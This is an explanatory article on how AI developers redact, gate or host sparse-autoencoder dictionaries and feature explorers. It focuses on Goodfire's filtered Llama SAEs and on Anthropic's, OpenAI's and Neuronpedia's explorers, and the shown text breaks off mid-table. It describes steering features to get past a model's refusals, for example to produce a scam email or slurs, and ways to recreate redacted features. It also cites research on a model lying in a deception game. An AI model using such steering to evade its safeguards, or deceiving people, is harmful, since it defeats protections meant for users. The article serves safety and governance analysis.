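# Redaction, gating and remote access as restrictions on interpretability artifacts

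## What are interpretability artifacts, and which parts can be withheld?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a model while it turns an input into an output. Besides papers, researchers in the field release interpretability artifacts, which are objects other people can use to read or change the inside of a model. Examples include dictionaries that break a model's internal numbers down into concepts, websites for browsing those dictionaries, vectors that shift a model's behaviour, and services that run experiments on a model's internals. A single collection can cover many models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the company's entire Gemma 3 family, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers several of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

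Some developers remove entries from a dictionary before releasing it, some hide the texts that show what an entry responds to, and some keep the whole artifact on their own servers and let outsiders use it only through an interface. What each restriction withholds depends on how the artifact works. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the sparse autoencoder is the most common kind of dictionary.

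### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model is a neural network made of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results on. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. Most interpretability work on language models looks at the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

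A single number in that vector usually has no clear meaning because it responds to many unrelated things. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has numbers for. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern spread across the whole vector, and the directions overlap slightly.

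A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few such directions, chosen from a large dictionary. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, trained one on Meta's model Llama 3 8B. In the notation of Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, it has two steps:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector for one token. The first line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds an offset b_enc, and applies a function σ. In Goodfire's case, σ replaces every negative number with zero. The result, h, is much longer than x and has one entry for each feature in the dictionary. One SAE in *REINS-SAE*, a set for the Qwen3.5 models, turns 2,560 numbers into 20,480. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own column in the matrix W_dec, called its decoder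 vector. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of h, adds up the results, and adds the offset b_dec. The total, x̂, approximates x.

Training pulls the SAE in two directions at once. Goodfire minimised the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁

whose first term penalises a poor copy of x and whose second term penalises the sum of the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant β sets the balance between the two. The outcome is a sparse h. In Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the company gives an average of 121 active features per token for the larger model and 91 for the smaller. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It also showed two defects that matter for any count of what a release leaves out. About 65% of its features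 were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. And the copy was imperfect: the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to a third in the reconstruction error, the part of x that the features miss.

Training produces numbered entries without names. To find out what an entry represents, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the encoder and collects the passages on which that entry is most active. These passages are called its activating examples. For an entry related to talking like a pirate, they would presumably be full of sailors' talk. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections of text, rather than from Anthropic's own training data.

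A feature label is a short description of the feature, usually written by a language model. Goodfire gave Anthropic's Claude examples from across the feature's range of activity, from weak to strong, and asked what they had in common. It then tested each label by checking whether a model could use it to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. The method is least reliable on some of the most influential features. These often activate on punctuation or formatting tokens, and Claude tended to describe the token though the feature stored information about the surrounding context. Examples and labels also cannot prove that a feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature might respond reliably to pirate talk without influencing what the model writes next, so they also test features by steering.

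### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations while it runs. With an SAE, the procedure begins by splitting the activations into what the dictionary captures and what it misses:

x = W_dec h + b_dec + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. The researcher then changes one entry of h, say entry i for the pirate feature, and leaves the others alone. Calling the altered list h̃, the new activations are

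x̃ = W_dec h̃ + b_dec + ε

and the remaining layers compute on x̃ in place of x. The error goes back in unaltered, so everything the SAE failed to capture stays as it was. (The version that Hussein and colleagues describe for newcomers simply substitutes the reconstruction, which would also discard ε.)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows how small the edit is:

x̃ − x = (h̃_i − h_i) d_i

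with d_i the decoder vector of feature i. All the other features cancel, and so does the error. Steering with an SAE feature comes down to adding a multiple of one vector to the residual stream. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B, writes the operation directly in that form, as x + αv, where v is the vector and α its strength. The encoder matters only for finding h_i, the feature's current value. On a question that has nothing to do with pirates that value is probably zero, and the encoder contributes nothing.

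*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes an experiment in which Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a talk-like-a-pirate feature. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at around 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size, but at 1 many were wrong, and the answer gave astronomical quantities in nautical units such as knots. Claude graded each answer for coherence and pirate style on a scale of 0 to 100, and it still gave high marks at 1.4, where every factual claim was false. Goodfire does not know why steering damages factual recall.

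Anthropic's experiments show a similar range of workable steering strengths. Templeton and colleagues set a feature to a multiple of its highest observed value at every token, mostly using multiples between −10 and 10. At extreme multiples, around 100, the model typically broke down and could repeat one token indefinitely.

### The parts of an artifact

An SAE release can therefore contain several parts that a developer can share or withhold separately. The table uses the pirate feature as an example.

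| Part | What a person can do with it alone | What also needs the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | Read the passages and guess that the feature concerns pirate speech | Run the passages through the model to confirm the guess (this takes the encoder too) |
| Labels | Search for "pirate" and find the feature's number | Put the number to use, together with the matching decoder vector |
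| Decoder vectors | Compare directions, and group the pirate feature with its neighbours | Steer the model into pirate speech |
| Encoder | Almost nothing, since its input is the model's activations | Detect the feature in any text, and collect new activating examples |
| Steering interface | Make the hosted model talk like a pirate, with no other part in hand | Nothing: whoever holds the weights and the decoder vector can do without it |
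| Model weights | Run the model, record its activations, retrain it, or train a new SAE | |

The steering interface requires the least from its user. With Auto Steer, a function of Goodfire's service, the user typed a request in plain language, such as "be funny", without handling any activations. *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes how the software then generated examples with and without that behaviour, found the features that distinguished them, and returned a short list of feature numbers with values to set.

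Someone who has the model's weights can make substitutes for the other artifacts. Templeton and colleagues tried steering without a dictionary in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. For each case, they built a steering vector from a handful of texts by taking the average activations on texts that showed the concept and subtracting the average on texts that did not. In two cases the vector worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, including secrecy, flattery and errors in code, only the feature steered the model usefully. They expect that, with more examples, such vectors might match or beat features. The dictionary's decoder vectors therefore mostly save labour. The dictionary has to be trained only once, and finding a feature for a given concept then typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts.

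A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download and run its trained parameters, as with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and closed weights if outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Claude 3 Sonnet was a closed model, proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and the paper about its features doesn't report the model's size. Readers could browse those features with their labels and examples, but they couldn't use them to steer the model because they didn't have its weights.

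Interpretability artifacts for open models may also be released in parts. *REINS-SAE* contains only SAE weights, without the base models, the training text or the passages that would show what each feature responds to. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, hosts *Qwen Scope*, where visitors can browse features of a small Qwen model but could not, when the page went up, search for them by running new text through the model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to the website Hugging Face for the SAE weights and to Neuronpedia for a demonstration. Labels can also circulate by themselves. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* advertises 1.3 million explanations written by its community, alongside 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

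The pieces can even carry different legal terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the licences of everything its authors used, including transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but encode activations at one place in the model and reconstruct those at another. The Gemma 3 models are under Google's own terms of use, while the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for them are under a Creative Commons licence. Another set of transcoders, made for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, was used with the maker's permission, and the paper lists no licence for it.

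### What the restrictions are for

Developers who hold parts back are trying to prevent three harms, and each of them runs through different parts of the artifact.

Exposure to offensive or illegal text is the simplest risk, because a reader can encounter it without using a model. Activating examples are real passages, and those that activate a feature most strongly tend to be the most extreme. Templeton and colleagues found a general harm feature that responds to drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, and they chose not to link to its examples. They also kept features for racism and hatred out of the main text, though an appendix lists many of them with a warning. Most of the features that concerned Goodfire related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the SAE had learned from its training data, a large public set of conversations between people and chatbots.

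A steered model can also produce harmful output that it would otherwise refuse to write. Claude 3 Sonnet declined to write an email requesting money, but wrote a scam email when its scam-email feature was set to ten times its maximum. With a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, the model alternated between racist abuse and denunciations of itself for the abuse. Templeton and colleagues note that this kind of steering forces the model to act against its training and doesn't show how it normally behaves. Some features that Goodfire tried were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Causing this harm requires either a steering interface or both the decoder vectors and the weights, so withholding examples alone does not prevent it.

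The remaining worry is that a dictionary could help someone find dangerous knowledge inside a model. A user can search labelled features like the index of a book, find the relevant one, and then strengthen it or study when it activates. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* located its candidate features this way, for a harmless subject, with Neuronpedia's label search. Templeton and colleagues found a feature related to the production of biological weapons, and they say that it could clearly play a role in harmful behaviour. This does not show that the feature leads to usable information. A model can represent a topic without knowing much about it, and the passages they print for this feature discuss such weapons in general terms. In late 2024 Goodfire judged that open SAEs for the leading open models did not meaningfully affect biological risks, because the models themselves did not seem capable enough.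 That argument depends mostly on the base model rather than the SAE, so it weakens as open models improve. Goodfire acknowledged this when it promised to keep tracking the risk.

The three kinds of restriction are redaction, gating and remote access. Redaction means removing or not publishing part of an artifact, such as certain features or their examples. Anthropic's unlinked examples are a minor case, since the feature stays in the paper and only the text behind it is missing. Goodfire went further and deleted whole features from its dictionaries.

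Gating means giving an artifact or function only to approved users, or only through a controlled service. Goodfire combined gating with redaction by releasing a moderated dictionary to the public and letting safety researchers write to the company to request the unmoderated one. It also offered steering to customers through an API it controlled. Goodfire retired that API in February 2026, but it had also offered SAEs as downloads, and closing a service does not remove the copies people already have.

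Remote execution means running a researcher's experiment on a server that holds the model and returning the results. Unlike a steering interface, which offers a fixed set of operations, it lets researchers write their own experiments within the server's limits. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, does this for open models that are too large for most university groups to run. The same arrangement for a closed model would give outside researchers access to activations they could not otherwise obtain.

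## How are harmful features removed from a released feature set?

Goodfire's dictionaries for Meta's Llama models are the clearest case of a developer deleting whole features before release. The company did this in three releases between September 2024 and January 2025. It published rough totals for two of the dictionaries but did not describe most of the procedure.

### What Goodfire filtered

Goodfire first filtered features in a research preview on 25 September 2024, a desktop chat program that ran Llama 3 8B with an SAE attached at layer 19. It trained that SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat dataset from which its SAEs learned features for graphic crime. Goodfire had also tried web text and mixtures of sources, but the resulting features worked less well for chat and steering.

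Before the preview opened, Goodfire added moderation for the features, their sample texts, user inputs and model outputs. It claimed to have filtered out a significant portion of the material that violated "our API categories", which it did not list.

*Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* reports that Goodfire removed features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours before releasing Ember, a hosted service that let customers steer Llama models. It does not define these categories or give examples.

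On 23 December 2024 the company added Llama 3.3 70B to the service and stated what share of each dictionary it had removed. On 10 January 2025 it released the SAEs behind the service as downloads, one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The announcement does not mention that anything is missing, but the model cards, the description pages that accompany the files on Hugging Face, state that Goodfire removed "toxic features" from both dictionaries before release. Neither card explains whether "toxic" covers the same three groups as the safety page.

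The files came without labels. The cards directed readers to Ember's software kit for them, but readers could no longer use it after Goodfire retired the service. In September 2026 Goodfire still offered both files, last updated on 11 January 2025, without a list of the removed entries.

Outsiders cannot reconstruct how Goodfire chose which features to remove. The company has not said whether it judged features by their labels, their activating examples or both. It also has not said whether a person or a model made the decisions, how strict the cut-off was, or what happened to borderline cases. Labels would have been the obvious thing to filter on, because Goodfire's pipeline already used Claude to label every live feature.

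Goodfire tested those labels fairly hard. For each one, it found the ten most similar labels in the dictionary. It then gave a language model the feature's description and four texts, one that activated the feature and three distractors, and repeated this ten times to see how reliably the model picked the right text. The company reported that its labels could separate even similar features, which is good evidence that a label fits its feature's examples. Moderation also requires judging whether the feature is harmful. For example, an invented label like "descriptions of stab wounds" could accurately describe a feature for crime scenes or one for first aid.

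### What the 30% and the 3.5% count

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% of those in the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. Both figures include dead features.

Turning the shares into counts requires the number of entries in each dictionary, which the model cards do not give. For the smaller model, *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 65,536 entries, 16 times the 4,096 numbers in one of the model's activation vectors. For the larger model, the file size implies the same number of entries. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 8,192 numbers per activation vector for the 70B size, so an SAE with 65,536 entries would need an encoder and a decoder matrix of 65,536 × 8,192 numbers each. At four bytes per number, the two matrices would take up 4.29 gigabytes. The file in Goodfire's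 *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* uses that number format and is 4.3 gigabytes.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer the SAE reads | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 |
| Entries in the dictionary | 65,536 (reported by Bohacek and colleagues) | 65,536 (inferred from the file size) |
| Share removed, dead features included | about 30% | about 3.5% |
| Entries removed, dead features included | about 19,700 | about 2,300 |

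Goodfire removed at most about 19,700 harmful features from one dictionary and at most about 2,300 from the other. The true numbers could be far lower, because the company has not said how many of the removed entries were dead.

The comparison between the two models suggests that dead features account for much of the larger figure. Goodfire removed between eight and nine times as many features from the 8B dictionary as from the other, although both seem to have the same number of entries. The amount of criminal content in the training data cannot explain that gap, because Goodfire trained both SAEs on the same chats. If harmful features made up no more than 3.5% of the 8B dictionary, then at least 26.5% of it was dead. That would not be unusual, since 65% of Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was dead. This remains an inference, because the two models may represent the same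 chats differently and Goodfire may have changed its filter between them.

Even an accurate count of harmful features would be a poor measure of harmful content. One feature may be active on one token in a hundred and another on one in a million, but each counts once. A dictionary can also hold several near-copies of the same feature, which would raise the count without adding content.

### Deleted rows or blank ones

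Removing an entry could mean cutting its row and column out of the matrices, which shortens the dictionary and moves every later entry up. It could also mean leaving the slot in place and overwriting its contents, for instance with zeros. Goodfire has not said which it did, but the files suggest that it left the slots in place.

Goodfire probably didn't delete the removed features and renumber the rest. Cutting 30% of 65,536 entries that way would end the 8B dictionary at about number 45,900, but Bohacek and colleagues work with feature 62,912. The 70B dictionary would end at about 63,200, but Neuronpedia lists a labelled feature at number 65,279 ("running large models"). The 70B file would also be about 4.1 gigabytes instead of 4.3. Both dictionaries could have started out larger and been cut to the same power of two, but that would be quite a coincidence.

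That leaves open what the slots now contain. The natural guess is zeros. If Goodfire zeroed a feature's encoder row, decoder column and offset, the entry would never activate and would look exactly like a dead one. If it zeroed only the decoder column, users could still see when the feature is active but could not steer with it. Browsing the features on Neuronpedia does not settle the question. Entry 44,478 has no label and no known activations there, which could mean that it was removed, that it is dead, or that it is too rare to appear in the 10,000 short prompts behind Neuronpedia's display.

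### What removal does to the activations

The effect of redaction on the model is easiest to follow with very small numbers. Suppose that a model's activations are only two numbers long and that the dictionary has two features, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no offset. On some token the activation is x = (3, 2). The encoder gives the first feature a value of 3 and the second a value of 2, so the reconstruction is

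x̂ = 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (3, 2)

and the reconstruction error is (0, 0). Now the developer removes the second feature. The first one keeps its value of 3, because the encoder computes each feature's value separately from x, and the remaining features do not adjust to fill the gap. The result is

x̂ = 3·(1, 0) = (3, 0)

ε = x − x̂ = (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2)

x̂ + ε = (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2)

The model computes on (3, 2) in both cases. The concept the second feature stood for is still in the activation at strength 2 and still influences what the model writes, but it is now in the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't describe.

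Redaction changes what a user of the dictionary can do. With both features available, the user could raise the second from 2 to 5 and send (3, 5) through the remaining layers, or lower it to 0 and send (3, 0). With only the first feature left, the user can set it to any value a, giving (a, 2), but can't change the second number. This prevents users from turning the concept off as well as from turning it up.

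Removing a dead feature has even less effect. Its value was already zero, so removing it leaves the reconstruction and the error unchanged. The 30% and 3.5% figures therefore include both entries whose removal is a loss to users and entries whose removal isn't.

All of this assumes that the SAE's reconstruction error is added back into the model, as in Goodfire's own steering method. Some experiments instead run the model on the reconstruction alone. In the example, the model would then compute on (3, 0), and the concept would disappear for as long as the SAE was in use. The redacted dictionary would also reconstruct the activation less accurately. Its squared error would rise from 0 to 4, and the activation's squared length is 13, so it would account for 69% of the activation instead of all of it. A researcher who measured how well Goodfire's public dictionaries reconstruct Llama's activations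 could not tell how much of the error came from training and how much from moderation.

Anyone with the weights can still add a multiple of (0, 1) to the activation directly. The direction is easy to guess when the activation has two numbers, but it takes work to find when there are 8,192, and a redacted dictionary no longer saves them that work. Someone could also train a new dictionary on the same public chats, and it would probably relearn many of the missing features.

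### Where filtering by label goes wrong

Whether or not Goodfire filtered by label, doing so is the easiest way to sort tens of thousands of features, and researchers already do something similar. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes a filter in which a language model classifies each feature as relevant to safety or not, based on its Neuronpedia label. The paper used the filter to find safety features to train with, but the same filter could produce a deletion list. Its instructions cover violence, hate speech, deception, privacy leaks and dangerous advice, but also refusals and ethical reasoning, so deleting everything it selected would remove some features that represent the model's good behaviour along with those that represent bad content.

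A filter based on labels inherits every mistake in them. Bohacek and colleagues had a model rewrite answers at seven levels of sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement for its own sake, and looked for features in Goodfire's 8B dictionary that became steadily more active as the level rose. Some of these features had default labels that fitted, others had labels that were only partly adequate, and a few had useless ones. One feature that tracked sycophancy was labelled as list markers in German and Russian descriptions, so anyone filtering out sycophancy by label would have left it in. The researchers generated new labels from their own data. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoided the problem by selecting features without labels, citing the limits of automatic labelling.

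The 70B dictionary has the same problem. Neuronpedia wrote its own labels for it, and the one for entry 45,033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which lists a British brand, a German word for teeth, electric bicycles and the French word for trees. A moderator could not use this label to decide whether to remove or keep the entry.

A filter can also miss duplicates of a harmful feature. Goodfire often found "echo" features, its name for several entries that seem to activate on the same inputs. Its training method does nothing to discourage them, because the sparsity term of the loss adds up the values of all the features, so two features at strength ½ add the same penalty as one feature at strength 1. In the two-number example, a dictionary might hold the vector (0, 1) twice, with each copy at a value of 1. If the filter removes only one copy, the reconstruction becomes (3, 1), and someone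 can still use the remaining copy to move the second number to any value.

Goodfire could normally strengthen a behaviour that had echoes by changing one feature, but it frequently had to set several features to negative values to prevent one. It suggests that the model may compensate when only one feature is suppressed, but it didn't test this explanation. A filter that catches two echoes out of three would therefore leave a feature that someone could use to increase the harmful behaviour, while a safety researcher trying to suppress it may have lost the features needed to do so.

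Harmful concepts are also spread over features that are not duplicates. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through SAEs for two models and took the features that responded most strongly or most often. It found three to eight relevant features per layer, even though crude vocabulary is among the easiest targets for a filter. Deception is harder to define. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from Goodfire's set, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and one about maintaining cover stories. All of these remained in the set after moderation. Goodfire may not have counted deception as a malicious behaviour, or may have judged the features more useful than dangerous. Without definitions, it is unclear whether the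 moderation missed these features.

It is also unclear whether removing these features would have withheld much. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B played a game that gave it a secret role and a reason to lie about it. The researchers tuned features with deception labels, including the tactical deception one, as far as −1 and +1, but the model kept lying. They suggest that either the dictionary does not capture whatever produces strategic lying or the labels are wrong. In either case, a feature's label would be a poor guide to what deleting it achieves. This was only one game, though, and the steering experiments on subjective experience did find an effect on a truthfulness benchmark, where the model averaged 0.44 with deception-related features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.

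A filter can also remove harmless features, which is hard to avoid when harmful features are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a 65,536-entry dictionary is harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of the harmful features and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would remove about 590 harmful features and about 1,300 harmless ones, and miss about 65 harmful ones. About two-thirds of the removed features would be harmless. The total removed would be 2.9% of the dictionary, below the 3.5% that Goodfire reported for the 70B model. A developer could make the filter flag fewer features to keep more of the harmless ones, but it would then miss more harmful ones.

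Even correct removals take away features that are useful to people working on safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces how a model comes to refuse a request. Features for the harmful concept become active first and trigger the features that directly produce the refusal. A researcher using a dictionary without the harmful concepts would see the refusal but could not see what triggered it.

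*Qwen-Scope* also shows that harmful features can be found without feature labels. Its developers compared how often each feature fired on toxic and clean examples, kept those that fired substantially more often on the toxic ones, and used them directly as a toxicity detector. A developer could choose features for deletion in the same way and avoid the problem of bad labels, but this would remove the same features that work as the detector. Goodfire itself promoted its SAEs for better safeguards against jailbreaks and for interpretable classification.

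Users of a redacted dictionary may not notice the gap. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in models, equips an AI agent with Goodfire's 70B dictionary and its feature labels. The tool runs the suspect model on 50 prompts, keeps the 50 most active features at each token, and discards those that are merely syntactic or do not fit together. About 121 of the dictionary's features are active on an average token, so if one of the top 50 has been removed, the 51st takes its place. An auditor looking for signs of a concept that Goodfire had deleted would see features for other concepts and no warning that any were missing. *AuditBench* does not mention the removed features where it describes the tool. Their effect on its results is unknown, since it depends on whether any of the hidden behaviours involved the deleted material.

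### A feature labelled "provide harmful output"

People can use Neuronpedia's copy of the 70B dictionary to examine the features left after filtering. Neuronpedia announced support for the dictionary in its *fall update* of 2025, and steering followed on 22 November. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* credits the dictionary to Goodfire, but the labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. This gave the public a second, searchable set of labels for the same features, available without Goodfire's service.

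Entry 38,228 is labeled "provide harmful output", so it looks like a feature that Goodfire should have caught. However, the entry showed no activating examples, which would be the main evidence for what the feature responds to. Neuronpedia reports that the feature is active on 0.047% of tokens. If that refers to its standard sample of 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, the feature is active on about 600 tokens, so the entry is neither dead nor blank.

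The other evidence is the list of words that the feature's decoder vector makes more likely. The list includes "hurt", "harm", "output", "anything", "produce" and "AI", along with meaningless fragments such as "ummer" and "ismet". The effects are small, with a score of 0.11 for the most strongly promoted word and about −0.09 for the most strongly suppressed fragments. The label may be little more than a phrase Gemini made from this list.

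This label could describe a user telling a chatbot to produce any output, harmful or not, or an instruction that the AI must never produce harmful output, or an ordinary conversation about AI safety. A moderator might reasonably delete a feature for users demanding harmful answers but would want to keep one for instructions forbidding them. The label fits both, so the entry doesn't prove that Goodfire's filter failed. Goodfire also never saw this label. It worked from different descriptions, written by Claude, and possibly from the texts themselves. Reading the activating examples and then steering with the feature would settle the question.

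Entry 38,228 has a three-word label on Neuronpedia, written by a small model. An automatic filter run on these labels would very likely delete the entry, and a critic could cite it to show that redaction missed harmful features, but both would be relying only on the label.

### Goodfire's view of the risk

Goodfire did not claim that its filtering prevented serious harm. When it published the shares in December 2024, it applied its argument about weak base models to persuasion as well as biological weapons. It also promised to develop safety evaluations as the foundation of a Responsible Scaling Plan, rules that tie safety measures to how capable its systems become. Goodfire mentioned no results from such evaluations in the January announcement or the model cards.

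Removing features from an artifact considered low-risk makes sense if the purpose was to keep offensive text and obviously abusive controls out of a commercial product. Ember's customers would have been searching the same features, and a company has good reason not to show its customers features describing graphic crimes, even if those features could not be misused. On this reading, the filtering addresses exposure to such content, which is a separate concern from the dangerous capabilities discussed in the argument about base models.

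Other researchers have also judged the risk to be low, but did not filter their features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) comes with newly trained SAEs and answers "not applicable" to a standard checklist question about safeguards, on the grounds that the SAEs are for small and medium-sized models and have no demonstrated dual-use risk (potential for harmful as well as beneficial use). This claim is weaker than Goodfire's, which gave a reason to expect little risk, and it can be true simply because nobody has looked for a risk.

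### Access on request

Goodfire invites safety researchers to email the company for access to the removed features, and repeats this invitation in the preview, on the safety page and on both model cards. In December 2024 it wrote that having the unmoderated SAEs would be valuable for some research. This gated access could make up for most of what researchers lose when features are removed. Someone tracing refusals or building a toxicity detector could in principle obtain the full dictionary and avoid the gaps described above.

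Goodfire's only public statement about how it decides on requests is that it evaluates them carefully to ensure responsible usage. It has published no criteria, and applicants cannot find out who counts as a safety researcher, whether students or independent researchers qualify, how long a decision takes, or whether they may publish results that identify the removed features. The rule on publication matters for scientific work because a paper about a feature that nobody else can inspect is difficult to check. The company has not said how many requests it has received or granted.

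No published study appears to have used the removed features. Researchers may have obtained them and not written about it, or may have found that they didn't need them. The public dictionary has been useful enough to support work on auditing, sycophancy and deception. Researchers who want a feature for harmful content can also use a dictionary for another open model whose developer removed nothing, without applying for access.

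## What do public feature explorers hide, and by what rules?

Goodfire removed features from files that researchers download. Many people instead see features through a feature explorer, a website with a page for each feature. A page typically shows the feature's label, its activating examples and the words it makes the model more likely to write. Whoever runs the explorer can hide things without deleting them, by leaving out a link, swapping the texts on display or publishing pages for only some of the features. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2024 with features from their own closed models. Neuronpedia, the largest public explorer, documents no filter.

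### Anthropic's unlinked feature

Templeton and colleagues built a small explorer into their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. For most of the features they discussed, they printed about five of the 20 passages that activated the feature most strongly. Readers could click on the feature's number to see a larger, random sample.

The researchers left the passages that most strongly activate hateful features out of the main paper, because these tend to be so offensive that they saw no need to print them. They discussed a milder related feature instead, which responds to talk about gender imbalance in jobs such as nursing. For the general harm feature they gave neither passages nor a link, because its examples "contain rather unpleasant content". They presented the features for biological weapons and scam emails as usual, each with a number, a link and five printed passages. One of those passages mentions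 anthrax.

These choices protect readers from offensive text. They don't address harmful steering or dangerous knowledge. But readers had no weights to steer with, and the passages came from public text collections, so offence was about the only harm the explorer could cause by itself.

The omissions did little even to protect readers from offence, because a reader can still reach hateful passages by scrolling down to the appendix and clicking. The appendix, which carries a content warning, lists dozens more features that might matter for safety. Six of these are under the heading "Toxicity, hate, and abuse", including one for racist slurs and one for slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity. Another 14 are under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks.

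The appendix may contain the feature that the main text left unlinked. Entry 1M/954062 responds to mentions of harm and abuse, including harm from drugs, credit-card theft and the sexual exploitation of minors. This closely matches the description of the unlinked feature, but the paper does not confirm that they are the same. The entry is listed under "Power-seeking behavior", where readers would not expect it, so the list probably had little editing.

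The unlinked feature is useful for safety research. Templeton and colleagues found it by asking the model how to make an illegal drug and calculating which feature contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal. They withheld the examples from the main text, although readers would need them to check the researchers' interpretation of the feature.

The researchers explained each omission where it occurred but did not state a general rule. Separately, because the model is proprietary, they left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

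### OpenAI's partial view of GPT-4

About two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) announced a dictionary of 16 million GPT-4 features, along with a paper, code and an explorer. OpenAI also released a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019, but it did not release the GPT-4 dictionary. Outsiders could read about GPT-4's features but did not have the encoder or decoder vectors.

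Withholding the dictionary kept private the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, a clue to the model's size. Each decoder vector has the same length, so publishing even one would have revealed it. Withholding the dictionary did little to prevent steering, because outsiders could not have steered the model without its weights anyway.

The explorer covered only about 0.4% of the dictionary's 16 million features. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, copied the notice that OpenAI displayed in the explorer: "Only 65536 features available." Neither the notice nor the announcement explains how OpenAI chose these features. OpenAI may have screened the features for harmful content, or it may have just limited how much data it hosted. The second seems likelier, because 65,536 is a power of two and screening would be unlikely to leave exactly that many.

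OpenAI's explorer also showed passages from The Pile in place of the company's internal training data. It used the "uncopyrighted" version, which omits several parts of the collection, including two sets of books and two of subtitles. The name suggests that copyright, and presumably the secrecy of the training data, mattered more here than preventing harm. Readers lose some evidence in the swap, because a feature that responds mainly to material absent from The Pile would look weak or muddled. The most interesting feature Willison had found combined God's approval, telling your doctor about your prescriptions and information passed to the Admiralty. That mixture may be a side effect of the substitute texts, but the feature may equally have no clear meaning, since OpenAI acknowledged that many of its features remain hard to interpret.

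Offensive content does not seem to have worried OpenAI much. One passage it chose for the announcement, to illustrate a feature about things being flawed, contains a swear word. OpenAI also went further than Anthropic by releasing whole dictionaries for GPT-2 under the permissive MIT licence (*Sparse autoencoders*, 2024). In the paper behind the release, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that they searched one GPT-2 dictionary of 131,072 features and quickly found features for profanity and child sexual content. OpenAI's announcement does not mention removing any features from the GPT-2 set. GPT-2 small is too weak to give anyone useful help with a dangerous project, so the remaining concern is again what readers might see.

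### What visitors can find on Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. As Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, it was for a time a video game in which players wrote explanations for neurons. They submitted over 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he dropped the game to focus on tools for researchers. Decode Research now runs the site, with support from Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and others.

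Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of data. Its dictionaries come from companies such as Google DeepMind, Alibaba and OpenAI, university groups, and individual researchers. Each feature has its own page and link, and visitors can type in text to see whether the feature activates. They can also search across 50 million features and other vectors.

A visitor can reach a feature by several routes, and hiding one part of an artifact would close only some of them.

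| Route to a feature | What the visitor supplies | What the operator would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
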